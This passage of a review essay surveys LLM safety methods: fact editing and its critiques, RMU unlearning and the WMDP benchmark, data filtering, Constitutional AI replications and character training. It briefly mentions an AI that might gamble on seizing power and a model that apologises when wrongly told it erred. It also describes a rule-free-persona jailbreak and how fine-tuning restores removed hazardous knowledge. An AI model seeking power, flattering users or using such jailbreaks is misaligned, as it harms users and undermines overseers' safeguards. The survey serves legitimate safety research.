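The LocFT-BF paper includes that comparison, and its method does not always score highest. On CounterFact's generalization test, which puts irrelevant text before the question, LocFT-BF succeeded 11.8% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. According to the paper, extra training examples largely close such gaps.

A more basic objection is that ordinary fine-tuning needs all the facts together, whereas the editing task assumes they arrive one by one. Yang and Tang's team answer that a developer can keep the old facts and retrain on the growing list. At the 0.27 seconds per edit they measured, retraining on 3,000 facts would take about 14 minutes. That seems acceptable for a nightly update, but not for a correction needed immediately.

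The paper attributes the one-at-a-time design to "existing codebases" and does not name EasyEdit. The toolkit's paper defines sequential editing as changing one fact after another, which fits the design but does not prove that its fine-tuning code worked that way. EasyEdit made FT-L, AdaLoRA and FT-M easy to use as baselines, but the published evidence does not settle whether it was also responsible for the training loop.

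### Critiques since late 2025

Better tests of recall do not show whether a model has understood a new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (October 2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine recent locate-then-edit methods on negated prompts. They edited a model to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. When they then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it again produced "English".

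After MEMIT edited CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. On ZsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits create a shortcut from the subject's name to the new answer that bypasses the words in between.

They also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate on CounterFact was 93.4% when the model had to produce the answer, but 37.3% when it had to judge the statement. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was more likely to reject the new fact than to accept it.

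The evidence is less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that every method collapses on every dataset. On WikiData-Counterfact, one of their four datasets, MEMIT gave the new answer for 77.5% of ordinary prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones, which is roughly what a sound edit should do. Their main results also lack a figure for unedited models. If an unedited Llama often completes "is not" with the language it learned as correct, part of the failure comes from the model rather than the edit. The failures on the true-or-false test are harder to explain this way.

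Liu and colleagues also took their choice of layers from EasyEdit, which they describe as a popular public repository. If those default layers suit some methods poorly, their critique has the same weakness as the studies it criticizes.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, went further in June 2026 and argued that changing weights is risky in principle. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren and colleagues measure the effect of an edit in direction k as:

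R = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the change the edit causes in that direction, n is the number of text samples, and σ measures how strongly the samples vary there. The typical size of the model's normal signal is therefore σ/√n. A change of 0.01 is negligible if the normal signal is 10, but it is ten times the signal if the signal is 0.001. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 40 million times the smallest.

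Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the formula shows a small edit can be relatively huge in some directions, but not that those directions matter to the model's answers, so their case depends on experiments. They report that weight editing consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple retrieval system, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, did better under every condition they tried. The reported damage is hard to reconcile with LocFT-BF's nearly unchanged score on general tests. The two teams used different tests, and Ren and colleagues put more weight on reasoning from the new facts.

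Some developers of editing methods accept much of the diagnosis and propose new methods to fix the problem. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2026), for example, designed theirs to address the "catastrophic interference" that they say existing approaches suffer when edits accumulate. UltraEdit, which EasyEdit's changelog describes as able to scale "stably to millions" of edits, answered 34.9% of the edited ZsRE questions after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in the comparison by Yang and Tang's team.

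### Popular with researchers, undocumented in products

EasyEdit makes it harder to tell whether editing methods spread because they were well packaged or because they had been shown to work, since the package included the test. Researchers who installed it got the methods, default settings, and a scoring program under which nearly every method appeared to work. EasyEdit may not have invented this lenient test, but it made it the easiest one to run. Papers could then cite scores above 90% as evidence. Researchers who chose editing methods because of those scores were responding to evidence, but the evidence came partly from the toolkit's defaults.

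The same convenience helped expose the problem. Someone had already made the six methods compatible, so Yang and Sun's team could run a new test of them on three models in less time than six separate programs would have taken. They could then distribute the stricter test to everyone who used the old one.

There is no evidence that developers have adopted weight editing. EasyEdit's news list, which covers March 2023 to July 2026, includes papers, tutorials, datasets and new methods, but no company that has used weight editing on a model it released. A company could do so without announcing it. Still, a developer who wants to correct a fact can use retrieval or ordinary fine-tuning, which did better than specialised editors in the most recent comparisons.

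## RMU and OpenUnlearning: removing hazardous knowledge with public code

Unlearning is meant to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model, such as everything it learned about one person, one novel or biological weapons, whereas model editing changes one fact at a time. The idea grew out of privacy law. Since 2018 the EU's data protection rules have let people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers began looking for ways to remove one person's data from a model without training a new one on everyone else's.

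Safety researchers later applied the idea to dangerous knowledge. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, and people keep finding prompts that get past refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed removing the knowledge instead. They released a test of hazardous knowledge, a removal method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), and code for both.

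The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous facts could help people misuse them, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a small part of it. Specialists then removed any questions they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and tested the models on those too. The models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public test as a stand-in for one on sensitive knowledge.

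### How RMU works

RMU fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The forget set resembles the knowledge to be removed, and for biology it consists of research papers. The retain set is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The code is public, but users have to register before they can download the biology papers, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a later study that also used the papers.

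Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's activations when the model reads a text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer for the same text. The double bars with a raised 2 mean squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The target for hazardous text is c·u. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that u is a random direction, made by drawing numbers between 0 and 1 and scaling the list to length one, and that c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The number α sets how much weight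 the retain set gets.

Suppose activations have only two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous sentence starts at (3, 1), which gives a forget loss of 3² + 7² = 58. An ordinary sentence starts at (1, 2), and its retain loss is zero because the model has not changed yet. After some training, the hazardous sentence is at (5, 7), with a loss of 2, and the ordinary one is at (1.1, 2.2), with a loss of 0.05. If α is 100, the ordinary sentence's drift adds 5 to the total loss, so the next training steps will mostly push that sentence back to where it was.

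After training, hazardous texts on quite different subjects all produce activations near the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion weights.

The first version of the paper described a method called CUT, which had the same two parts as RMU but a more complicated target. CUT compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. RMU uses a random direction instead, so users no longer have to work out what a novice's activations look like.

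### Accuracy before and after

The first version gives these scores for CUT on two open models. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, left the model with a biology score of 45.2% and lowered its general knowledge score by almost five points. Li and colleagues report that RMU reduced hazardous scores and left general ability mostly intact.

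The loss in general knowledge was small overall but larger in subjects close to the target. After CUT, Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators might reasonably ask about. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning on chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

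### Methods tied to their own benchmarks

Other researchers soon built on RMU. One variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the distance to the target separately for each piece of text, according to the size of its original activations. Another, in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), disturbs selected features of the activations instead of treating them all alike, as RMU does. RMU is still a standard baseline, and in November 2026 *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared its new method with RMU on WMDP.

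The code was only partly portable because each of the three main unlearning benchmarks in early 2025 had its own programs for preparing data, running methods and scoring results. TOFU tests whether a method can remove some of what a model has been trained to know about 200 invented authors. MUSE does the same with news articles and books, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes how scattered implementations made unlearning methods hard to compare. RMU was implemented only for WMDP. NPO, which trains a model to avoid unwanted text as if it were an answer that people had rejected, was formulated differently in TOFU and MUSE, so two papers could report "NPO" scores based on different calculations. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an altered version of its own predictions, was not implemented in any of the three benchmarks.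 Anyone who wanted to find out which method worked best would have had to rewrite much of the code.

OpenUnlearning, released in March 2025, combines unlearning benchmarks, methods, scoring and stress tests in one program. It started with the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, and its developers later added the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method. A privacy test from MUSE now works on TOFU, and RMU can run on all three benchmarks.

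To add a method, a researcher first writes a Python class containing what is new about it, often just the loss formula, and registers the class under a name. The class builds on a widely used training program from Hugging Face, which handles the rest of the training. The researcher then writes a short settings file with that name, the learning rate and any other parameters, and starts an experiment with a single command.

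The toolkit grew from 9 methods in an earlier version of the paper to 13 in the version that Dorna and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its use also grew. The earlier version reports more than 250 stars on GitHub and 20,000 downloads of the models released with the toolkit, while the conference slides report more than 400 stars, more than 100 forks and at least five methods contributed by others. That is a modest following next to EasyEdit's 2,700 stars, but unlearning is a narrower field.

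The repositories for TOFU and MUSE now direct users to OpenUnlearning for maintained code. This is good evidence of the toolkit's uptake in MUSE's case, but weaker evidence in TOFU's, because three of the toolkit's authors also created TOFU. Unlearning for models that handle images as well as text is at an earlier stage. *Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026) found that methods for these models were still tied to particular benchmarks, and offers a similar toolkit for them.

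### Thirty models with the knowledge and thirty without

A shared toolkit for model editing had spread a lenient test along with the editing methods. Dorna and colleagues checked the tests in their toolkit, OpenUnlearning, before using them to rank unlearning methods.

OpenUnlearning trained 30 small Llama models on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. The first group learned the facts in different forms, including biographies, questions and answers, and paraphrases. A perfect test of knowledge would score every model in the first group above every model in the second.

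To measure how close each test came, they used the AUC. This is the share of all possible pairs of models, one with the knowledge and one without, in which the test gives the higher score to the model with the knowledge. Ties count as half. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

ROUGE, a common test that measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, had an AUC of 0.79, so it put roughly 190 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order. It makes these errors because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Cairo", a model with no information about the author can write "The author was born in Lisbon" and match five of the six words.

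Dorna and colleagues also gave each test a robustness score, based on whether its results for about 400 models that had been through unlearning held up after compression and after further training. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the AUC and the robustness score, which stays low if either number is low.

| Test | AUC | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength (how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish it) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
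| Truth Ratio (whether the model prefers the right answer to a similar wrong one) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| MinK++ (whether a text looks like part of the training data) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The conference slides conclude that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". The experiment used one small model and fictional people, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models or real subjects.

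The 12 tests they examined did not include WMDP's multiple-choice accuracy, which is the main evidence for RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model can therefore do much better than chance without knowing any biology, and part of the drop in accuracy after unlearning may come from losing such tricks. After CUT, Zephyr scored 29.3%, well below 46%, so the method had evidently disrupted more than the model's knowledge of facts.

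### A ranking that depends on the averaging

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning attempts each. They scored each method on how much knowledge it removed, how well the model kept its other abilities, and privacy, meaning here how closely the model resembles one that never saw the text. The combined score is again a harmonic mean. The last column below is an ordinary average of the same three scores, added for comparison.

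| Method | Removal | Privacy | Other abilities | Combined | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

SimNPO comes first in both the official ranking and the ordinary average. RMU is a close second in the official ranking but falls behind GradDiff and AltPO under the ordinary average, where GradDiff rises from last place to second. Penalising GradDiff is reasonable because it removes so much that the model no longer behaves like one that never saw the text. But someone who cares about hazards and not privacy might weight the scores quite differently.

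Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ranking schemes produce very different orders, that different settings can change the result, and that the field has no agreed way to choose either. They also cite criticism of the popular benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, as weak measures of progress. RMU's second place was for removing knowledge of invented authors, so it is only indirect evidence of how well RMU removes weapons knowledge.

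### Further training often brings the knowledge back

Unlearning often doesn't last, which is a more serious problem for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that further training can consistently undo existing protections of this kind. Even training that a customer does for innocent reasons may weaken them. Dorna and colleagues point to studies in which models passed a test of unlearning but still held the knowledge. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place.

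Li and colleagues did not intend RMU to withstand later fine-tuning, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning as the last step before it serves the model. That argument holds for models that people reach only through the company's servers, but not for models that anyone can download, because the company can't control what happens to them afterward. The paper nevertheless states that unlearning reduces risk for open models too, which later evidence makes hard to defend.

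### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. Companies had reason to doubt this was worthwhile. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so careful screening looked expensive, and crude screening might remove a lot of useful science.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the approach by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Their filter first keeps any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of biology keywords, which lets through more than 90% of the data with almost no computing. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% as much computing as training.

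The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with enough keywords, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models scored close to chance on biology questions when they judged each possible answer separately, a format that makes guessing tricks harder. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

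The study did not test RMU. It used Circuit Breaking, which earlier work had found the most resistant to tampering, and a combination of Circuit Breaking with a second technique. Circuit Breaking is closely related to RMU, since both disrupt activations on harmful text while holding them steady on harmless text. RMU would probably have done no better, but the study does not show this directly.

Filtering has drawbacks that are not reflected in the 1% figure. The developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before training begins, and changing the list later means training another model. Only the organisation that trains the model can filter the training data, so researchers and small companies that start from somebody else's weights have to use a method like RMU or do without. Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information that appears in its prompt, for instance in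 web search results.

### What developers report using

The available documents provide clearer evidence that developers use filtering than that they use unlearning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download, for which durability matters most. OpenAI filtered the models' training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues list several other leading developers that mention filtering, but found that none said precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

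"Filtering" can also mean something much narrower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) divides the developers' safety work into data filtering and safety training after the main training run. The filters it describes target personal information and sexual content, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Its account of the safety work does not mention unlearning.

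Amazon used WMDP as one of four sets of automated questions when assessing whether its Nova Premier model could help people make weapons, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). This shows that a developer adopted the benchmark, but it is not evidence that it used RMU, since a company can measure hazardous knowledge without trying to remove it. The Frontier Model Forum mentions unlearning in general terms as a common mitigation, which is only weak evidence that developers use it.

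RMU was released with code, data and treated models, and was later added to OpenUnlearning, a toolkit that runs it with one command. This packaging probably explains its popularity as a baseline, especially since WMDP researchers don't have to rebuild it. But packaging does not seem to decide what developers use. They have instead reported using a technique that each company could build privately, even though it takes far more work to set up.

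It is unclear whether filtering spread because it had been shown to work. OpenAI built its filters for GPT-4o, released in 2024, before O'Brien and colleagues published the strongest public evidence that filtering works. Large developers may have had private evidence, or may have thought it prudent to leave out the worst material. They also already control the training data, so filtering fits into their existing work.

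### Whether removal is the right aim

Part of the disagreement about unlearning is over its goal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that people often confuse, removal and suppression. Removal means that particular data had no influence on the model's weights, while suppression means that the model is less likely to produce a certain kind of output. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress, and by these definitions so does RMU, since the model has already learned from the hazardous text.

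Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression is no substitute for removal. If a law requires a company to delete somebody's data, a model that merely avoids mentioning the person may not comply. Removal does not guarantee suppression either. In their example, an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw a recognisable Mickey, because the training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

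Hazardous knowledge poses the same difficulty, for filtering as much as for RMU, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Someone could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, but a model with no high school chemistry would be useless for many ordinary purposes. The danger also depends on the user, since a knowledgeable person may be missing only a single harmless detail, and no change to the model can control what that person does with it. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X".

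They see some uses for unlearning. When someone objects only that a company used their data without consent, retraining without the data may be enough, even if the model can still guess things about them. In other cases, the law may require only suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results about a person without necessarily erasing the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators could judge companies on whether they made a reasonable effort to remove or suppress information, since perfect results are unlikely.

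People who work on unlearning would accept much of this. Li and colleagues present unlearning as one part of a larger solution and suggest pairing it with controlled access. The public would get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security researchers would get the original. This partly answers the objection about useful knowledge, but the company would have to decide who qualifies. Dorna and colleagues stress that no developer can afford to retrain a large model for every deletion request, and they expect better tests to lead to better methods.

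O'Brien and colleagues' experiments support keeping suppression, although their paper favours filtering. Their filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, a problem that more thorough filtering would not fix. Adding Circuit Breaking largely prevented this, and the combination also resisted several other attacks better than either method alone, though it did not withstand every attack they tried.

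## Constitutional AI and character training: laboratory methods rebuilt by outsiders

RMU came with working code, but no public document shows a developer using it on a released model. Anthropic, by contrast, has trained Claude with Constitutional AI since 2023, but outsiders who wanted to try the method had to write most of the software themselves.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically needed tens of thousands of human comparisons between answers. It had also made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive, because the workers who compared answers rewarded it for refusing to engage. Bai and colleagues replaced the harm labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution, which a language model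 applied. They still used human labels for helpfulness.

### From a written principle to a trained model

The six-step process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so the model often complied with harmful requests.

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random, and the model criticises its own answer in the light of it.
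3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model that has had no assistant training on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judges which of them better fits a randomly chosen principle.
6. A preference model learns to predict these judgements. The assistant then writes more answers, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights to raise the scores. This last part is reinforcement learning.

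Suppose a user asks how to read a housemate's private messages, and the model suggests a way. The critique is that this would invade the housemate's privacy, and the revision is a refusal that gives the reason. In step 4, the new model is trained on the question and the revision, but not the critique.

The program gives the judge in step 5 the two answers as options A and B, then reads the probability the judge assigns to each letter. If those are 0.3 and 0.1, dividing each by their sum gives 75% and 25%, and the preference model trains on those figures. This worked much better than recording A as the winner. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

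"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes assistants with up to 52 billion weights, trained using 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better answer. At a given level of helpfulness, the crowdworkers found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive, although too much training made them preachy.

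The comparison with human feedback was not quite even. For the comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The human labels were collected earlier, when workers picked the more harmless answer and so often rewarded dodging. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from the change in instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

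The experiments also suggested that the method can work without accurate critiques or a long list of principles. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied.

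### What Anthropic published

The Constitutional AI paper contains the principles and the example critiques and revisions that show the model what to do. A public repository includes these too, along with sample answers and the multiple-choice questions used to test AI judges. Anthropic had already released the human-written harmful prompts alongside an earlier paper.

Anthropic did not release the training code, the helpful model the process starts from, the preference models or the finished assistant. For some training settings, the paper refers readers to Anthropic's earlier work. Outsiders could copy the wording of every instruction, but they had to find another model and write or borrow the code to train it.

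Bai and colleagues expected the first four steps to be especially easy for others to use, since those steps need no reinforcement learning on large models. They saw this partly as a risk, because someone could use the same steps to train a harmful model.

### Hugging Face's version

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) appeared 14 months after Anthropic's paper. The team used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model that follows instructions well and has few safeguards, to write the answers, critiques and revisions. They took the principles from Anthropic's example constitution but replaced the demonstrations because their model was very different from Anthropic's. Without demonstrations, the revisions often began with unwanted phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response".

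The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset. The team split about 42,600 of them in half, using one half for fine-tuning on revisions and the other for preference training. For the last step, they used DPO on pairs made up of the model's first answer and the revision, and always counted the revision as better. No AI judge compared the answers, so this version left out step 5.

To measure safety, the team gave the models ten harmful prompts and counted how often each model avoided an undesirable answer. They repeated the test with an instruction to behave safely, and again with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an AI without rules.

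| | Plain prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions, then DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Revisions only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Baseline | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Ten prompts are too few to show much. On the plain prompts, the constitutional model and the baseline differed five times, and the constitutional model did better each time. If the two were equally safe, all five differences would favour the same model about one time in 16. A perfect score is also weak evidence, because a model that fails on a quarter of such prompts would still get ten out of ten about one time in 18. The prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the team described its own judging as "vibes based". Still, the constitutional model did better in all four columns, so there was probably some real effect.

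The two upper rows are identical, so the test shows no safety benefit from preference training. In the original experiments, the corresponding stage made models significantly less harmful. Hugging Face's version may have lost that benefit by leaving out the judge, or ten prompts may have been too few to show it.

Training on the revisions did not make the model less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributed the gain mostly to Mistral 7B Instruct, a fairly capable assistant that had written the text the new model learned from.

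### NVIDIA's version and studies of small models

NVIDIA's *Constitutional AI*, a tutorial for its NeMo-Aligner training library, stays closer to the paper. It also trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but uses a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, to choose between answers according to the principles. The user then trains a preference model on these choices and human judgements of helpfulness, and finishes with reinforcement learning. The tutorial gives a command for nearly every step but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether the method works on a model of that size.

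| | Original | Hugging Face | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of trained model | Up to 52 billion weights | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Demonstrations | From Anthropic | Newly written | Supplied by the user |
| Choice of the better answer | AI judge | Always the revision | AI judge |
| Final training | Reinforcement learning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
| Safety results | Thousands of human comparisons | Ten prompts | None |

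The tutorial was in NVIDIA's documentation by version 24.07 and was still there in version 25.02. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation*, for a newer library, listed guides to fine-tuning, DPO, preference models and reinforcement learning, but none to Constitutional AI. Users can still build the method from those techniques.

Studies of small models have had mixed results. Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing the models' tendency to refuse. Self-critique greatly reduced harm in the models based on Llama, but Gemma and Qwen had trouble recognising harmful answers. Removing the refusals may have damaged that ability, so the result may not apply to ordinary Gemma and Qwen models.

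In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) had more success with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Training in eight languages halved the number of harmful responses relative to a baseline, and the reduction was especially large for harms specific to a culture. Bevan released the models, data and code, so this version is easier to run than the original.

### The same name for different claims

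These projects test a weaker claim than the one in the 2022 paper. Bai and colleagues claimed that a model's judgements could replace human labels about harm, with results at least as good. Testing that requires a comparison with a model trained on human labels, which neither Hugging Face nor NVIDIA reports. Hugging Face's version can't test the claim because it doesn't use a model to judge between answers. It does support the more modest claim that a model can use written principles to produce useful training examples for a safer model.

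Model size is another obstacle to replication. Bai and colleagues found that models got much better at identifying harm as they became more capable. Anthropic later tried replacing the whole list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* reports that the largest models could learn harmless behaviour from it. If the method depends on the model's understanding of a principle, failure in a 7-billion-parameter model is poor evidence against the method, and success there doesn't confirm Anthropic's results at 52 billion.

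Anthropic's results are therefore still largely its own. Outsiders have reproduced the procedure in outline, but they have not repeated the central experiment.

### Character training

Bai and colleagues suggested that the same method could change a model's tone or give it a persona. In 2024, Anthropic used a similar method, which it called character training, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness in Claude 3.

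Anthropic described character training in a blog post and interviews, without releasing code. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on it at Anthropic. In her explanation, researchers write down a trait, then Claude invents questions that might bring it out, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Askell called this a variant of Constitutional AI. Anthropic also said that its researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

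Outsiders had less to work from with character training than with Constitutional AI, which came with its full list of principles and its demonstrations. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) complained that although industry used character training extensively, it had no clean public recipes or tests. Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, helped produce one.

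Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) call *Open Character Training* the first open implementation of character training. The team included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, but they write that companies have not disclosed their methods in full. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". In the first of two training stages, a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, while the model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements. The researchers then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers.

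In the second stage, the new model wrote about itself. It produced 10,000 responses to prompts such as a request for its biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. The researchers then fine-tuned it on this text, hoping to fill in details of the character that the original statements left out.

They compared the result with describing the persona in the prompt and with steering the model's activations, which both take less compute. They told each model to drop any act and respond naturally, then used a separate program, called a classifier, to guess the persona from the response. Models easily dropped prompted personas. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and character training performed best on average.

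Another model also judged which responses were more coherent. It picked character training over prompting in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but only 57% on Gemma. It picked character training over steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the model answers used in training and judged coherence, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own, a weakness that Maiya and colleagues partly acknowledge. The claim that ordinary personas barely affected general ability is also slightly overstated. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona meant to promote human flourishing.

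Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, but restricted access to the risky models. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how closely their method resembles Claude's training. According to Askell, Claude ranked its own answers. The open version instead trains a model to imitate a stronger one, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better.

### Research that builds on the open version

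Other researchers soon used the released models. The LessWrong post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a test of ten of the personas in ordinary chat and in emails the models sent while working as agents. The original team's classifier recognised the personas with scores of 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1 in chat, but only 0.29 to 0.55 in emails.

This limit matters because companies increasingly use models as agents. But the classifier was trained on chat responses, so it may have been worse at recognising character in emails. A reader also suggested that the models might show less of their character in any email, whether or not they were acting as agents. The post presents its chat scores as a reproduction of the paper's, but the paper's scores come from a harder test, in which the model had to return to its character after an out-of-character first answer.

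*Persona cartography* adapted the method to the Big Five personality traits and applied it to models with up to 32 billion weights. The team also trained a control model with instructions not to change any of the traits. Yet when users wrongly told the control model that it had made a mistake, how often it apologised changed almost as much as in a model trained to be agreeable. The training process can evidently change behaviour in ways the constitution does not specify.

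*A list of research directions in character training* starts from the open version of the method but questions its use of DPO. It suggests replacing DPO with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the word-by-word preferences of a teacher model that has been given the constitution.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used that approach to train caution about money and other resources. Their reasoning was that people could more easily pay a cautious AI to cooperate than one willing to gamble on seizing power. They defined the value of x dollars as:

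u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average value is −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), or −0.684, the same as for a certain $38. The model should therefore take a sure $40 over the flip, even though the flip pays $50 on average. It should still take a good gamble, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

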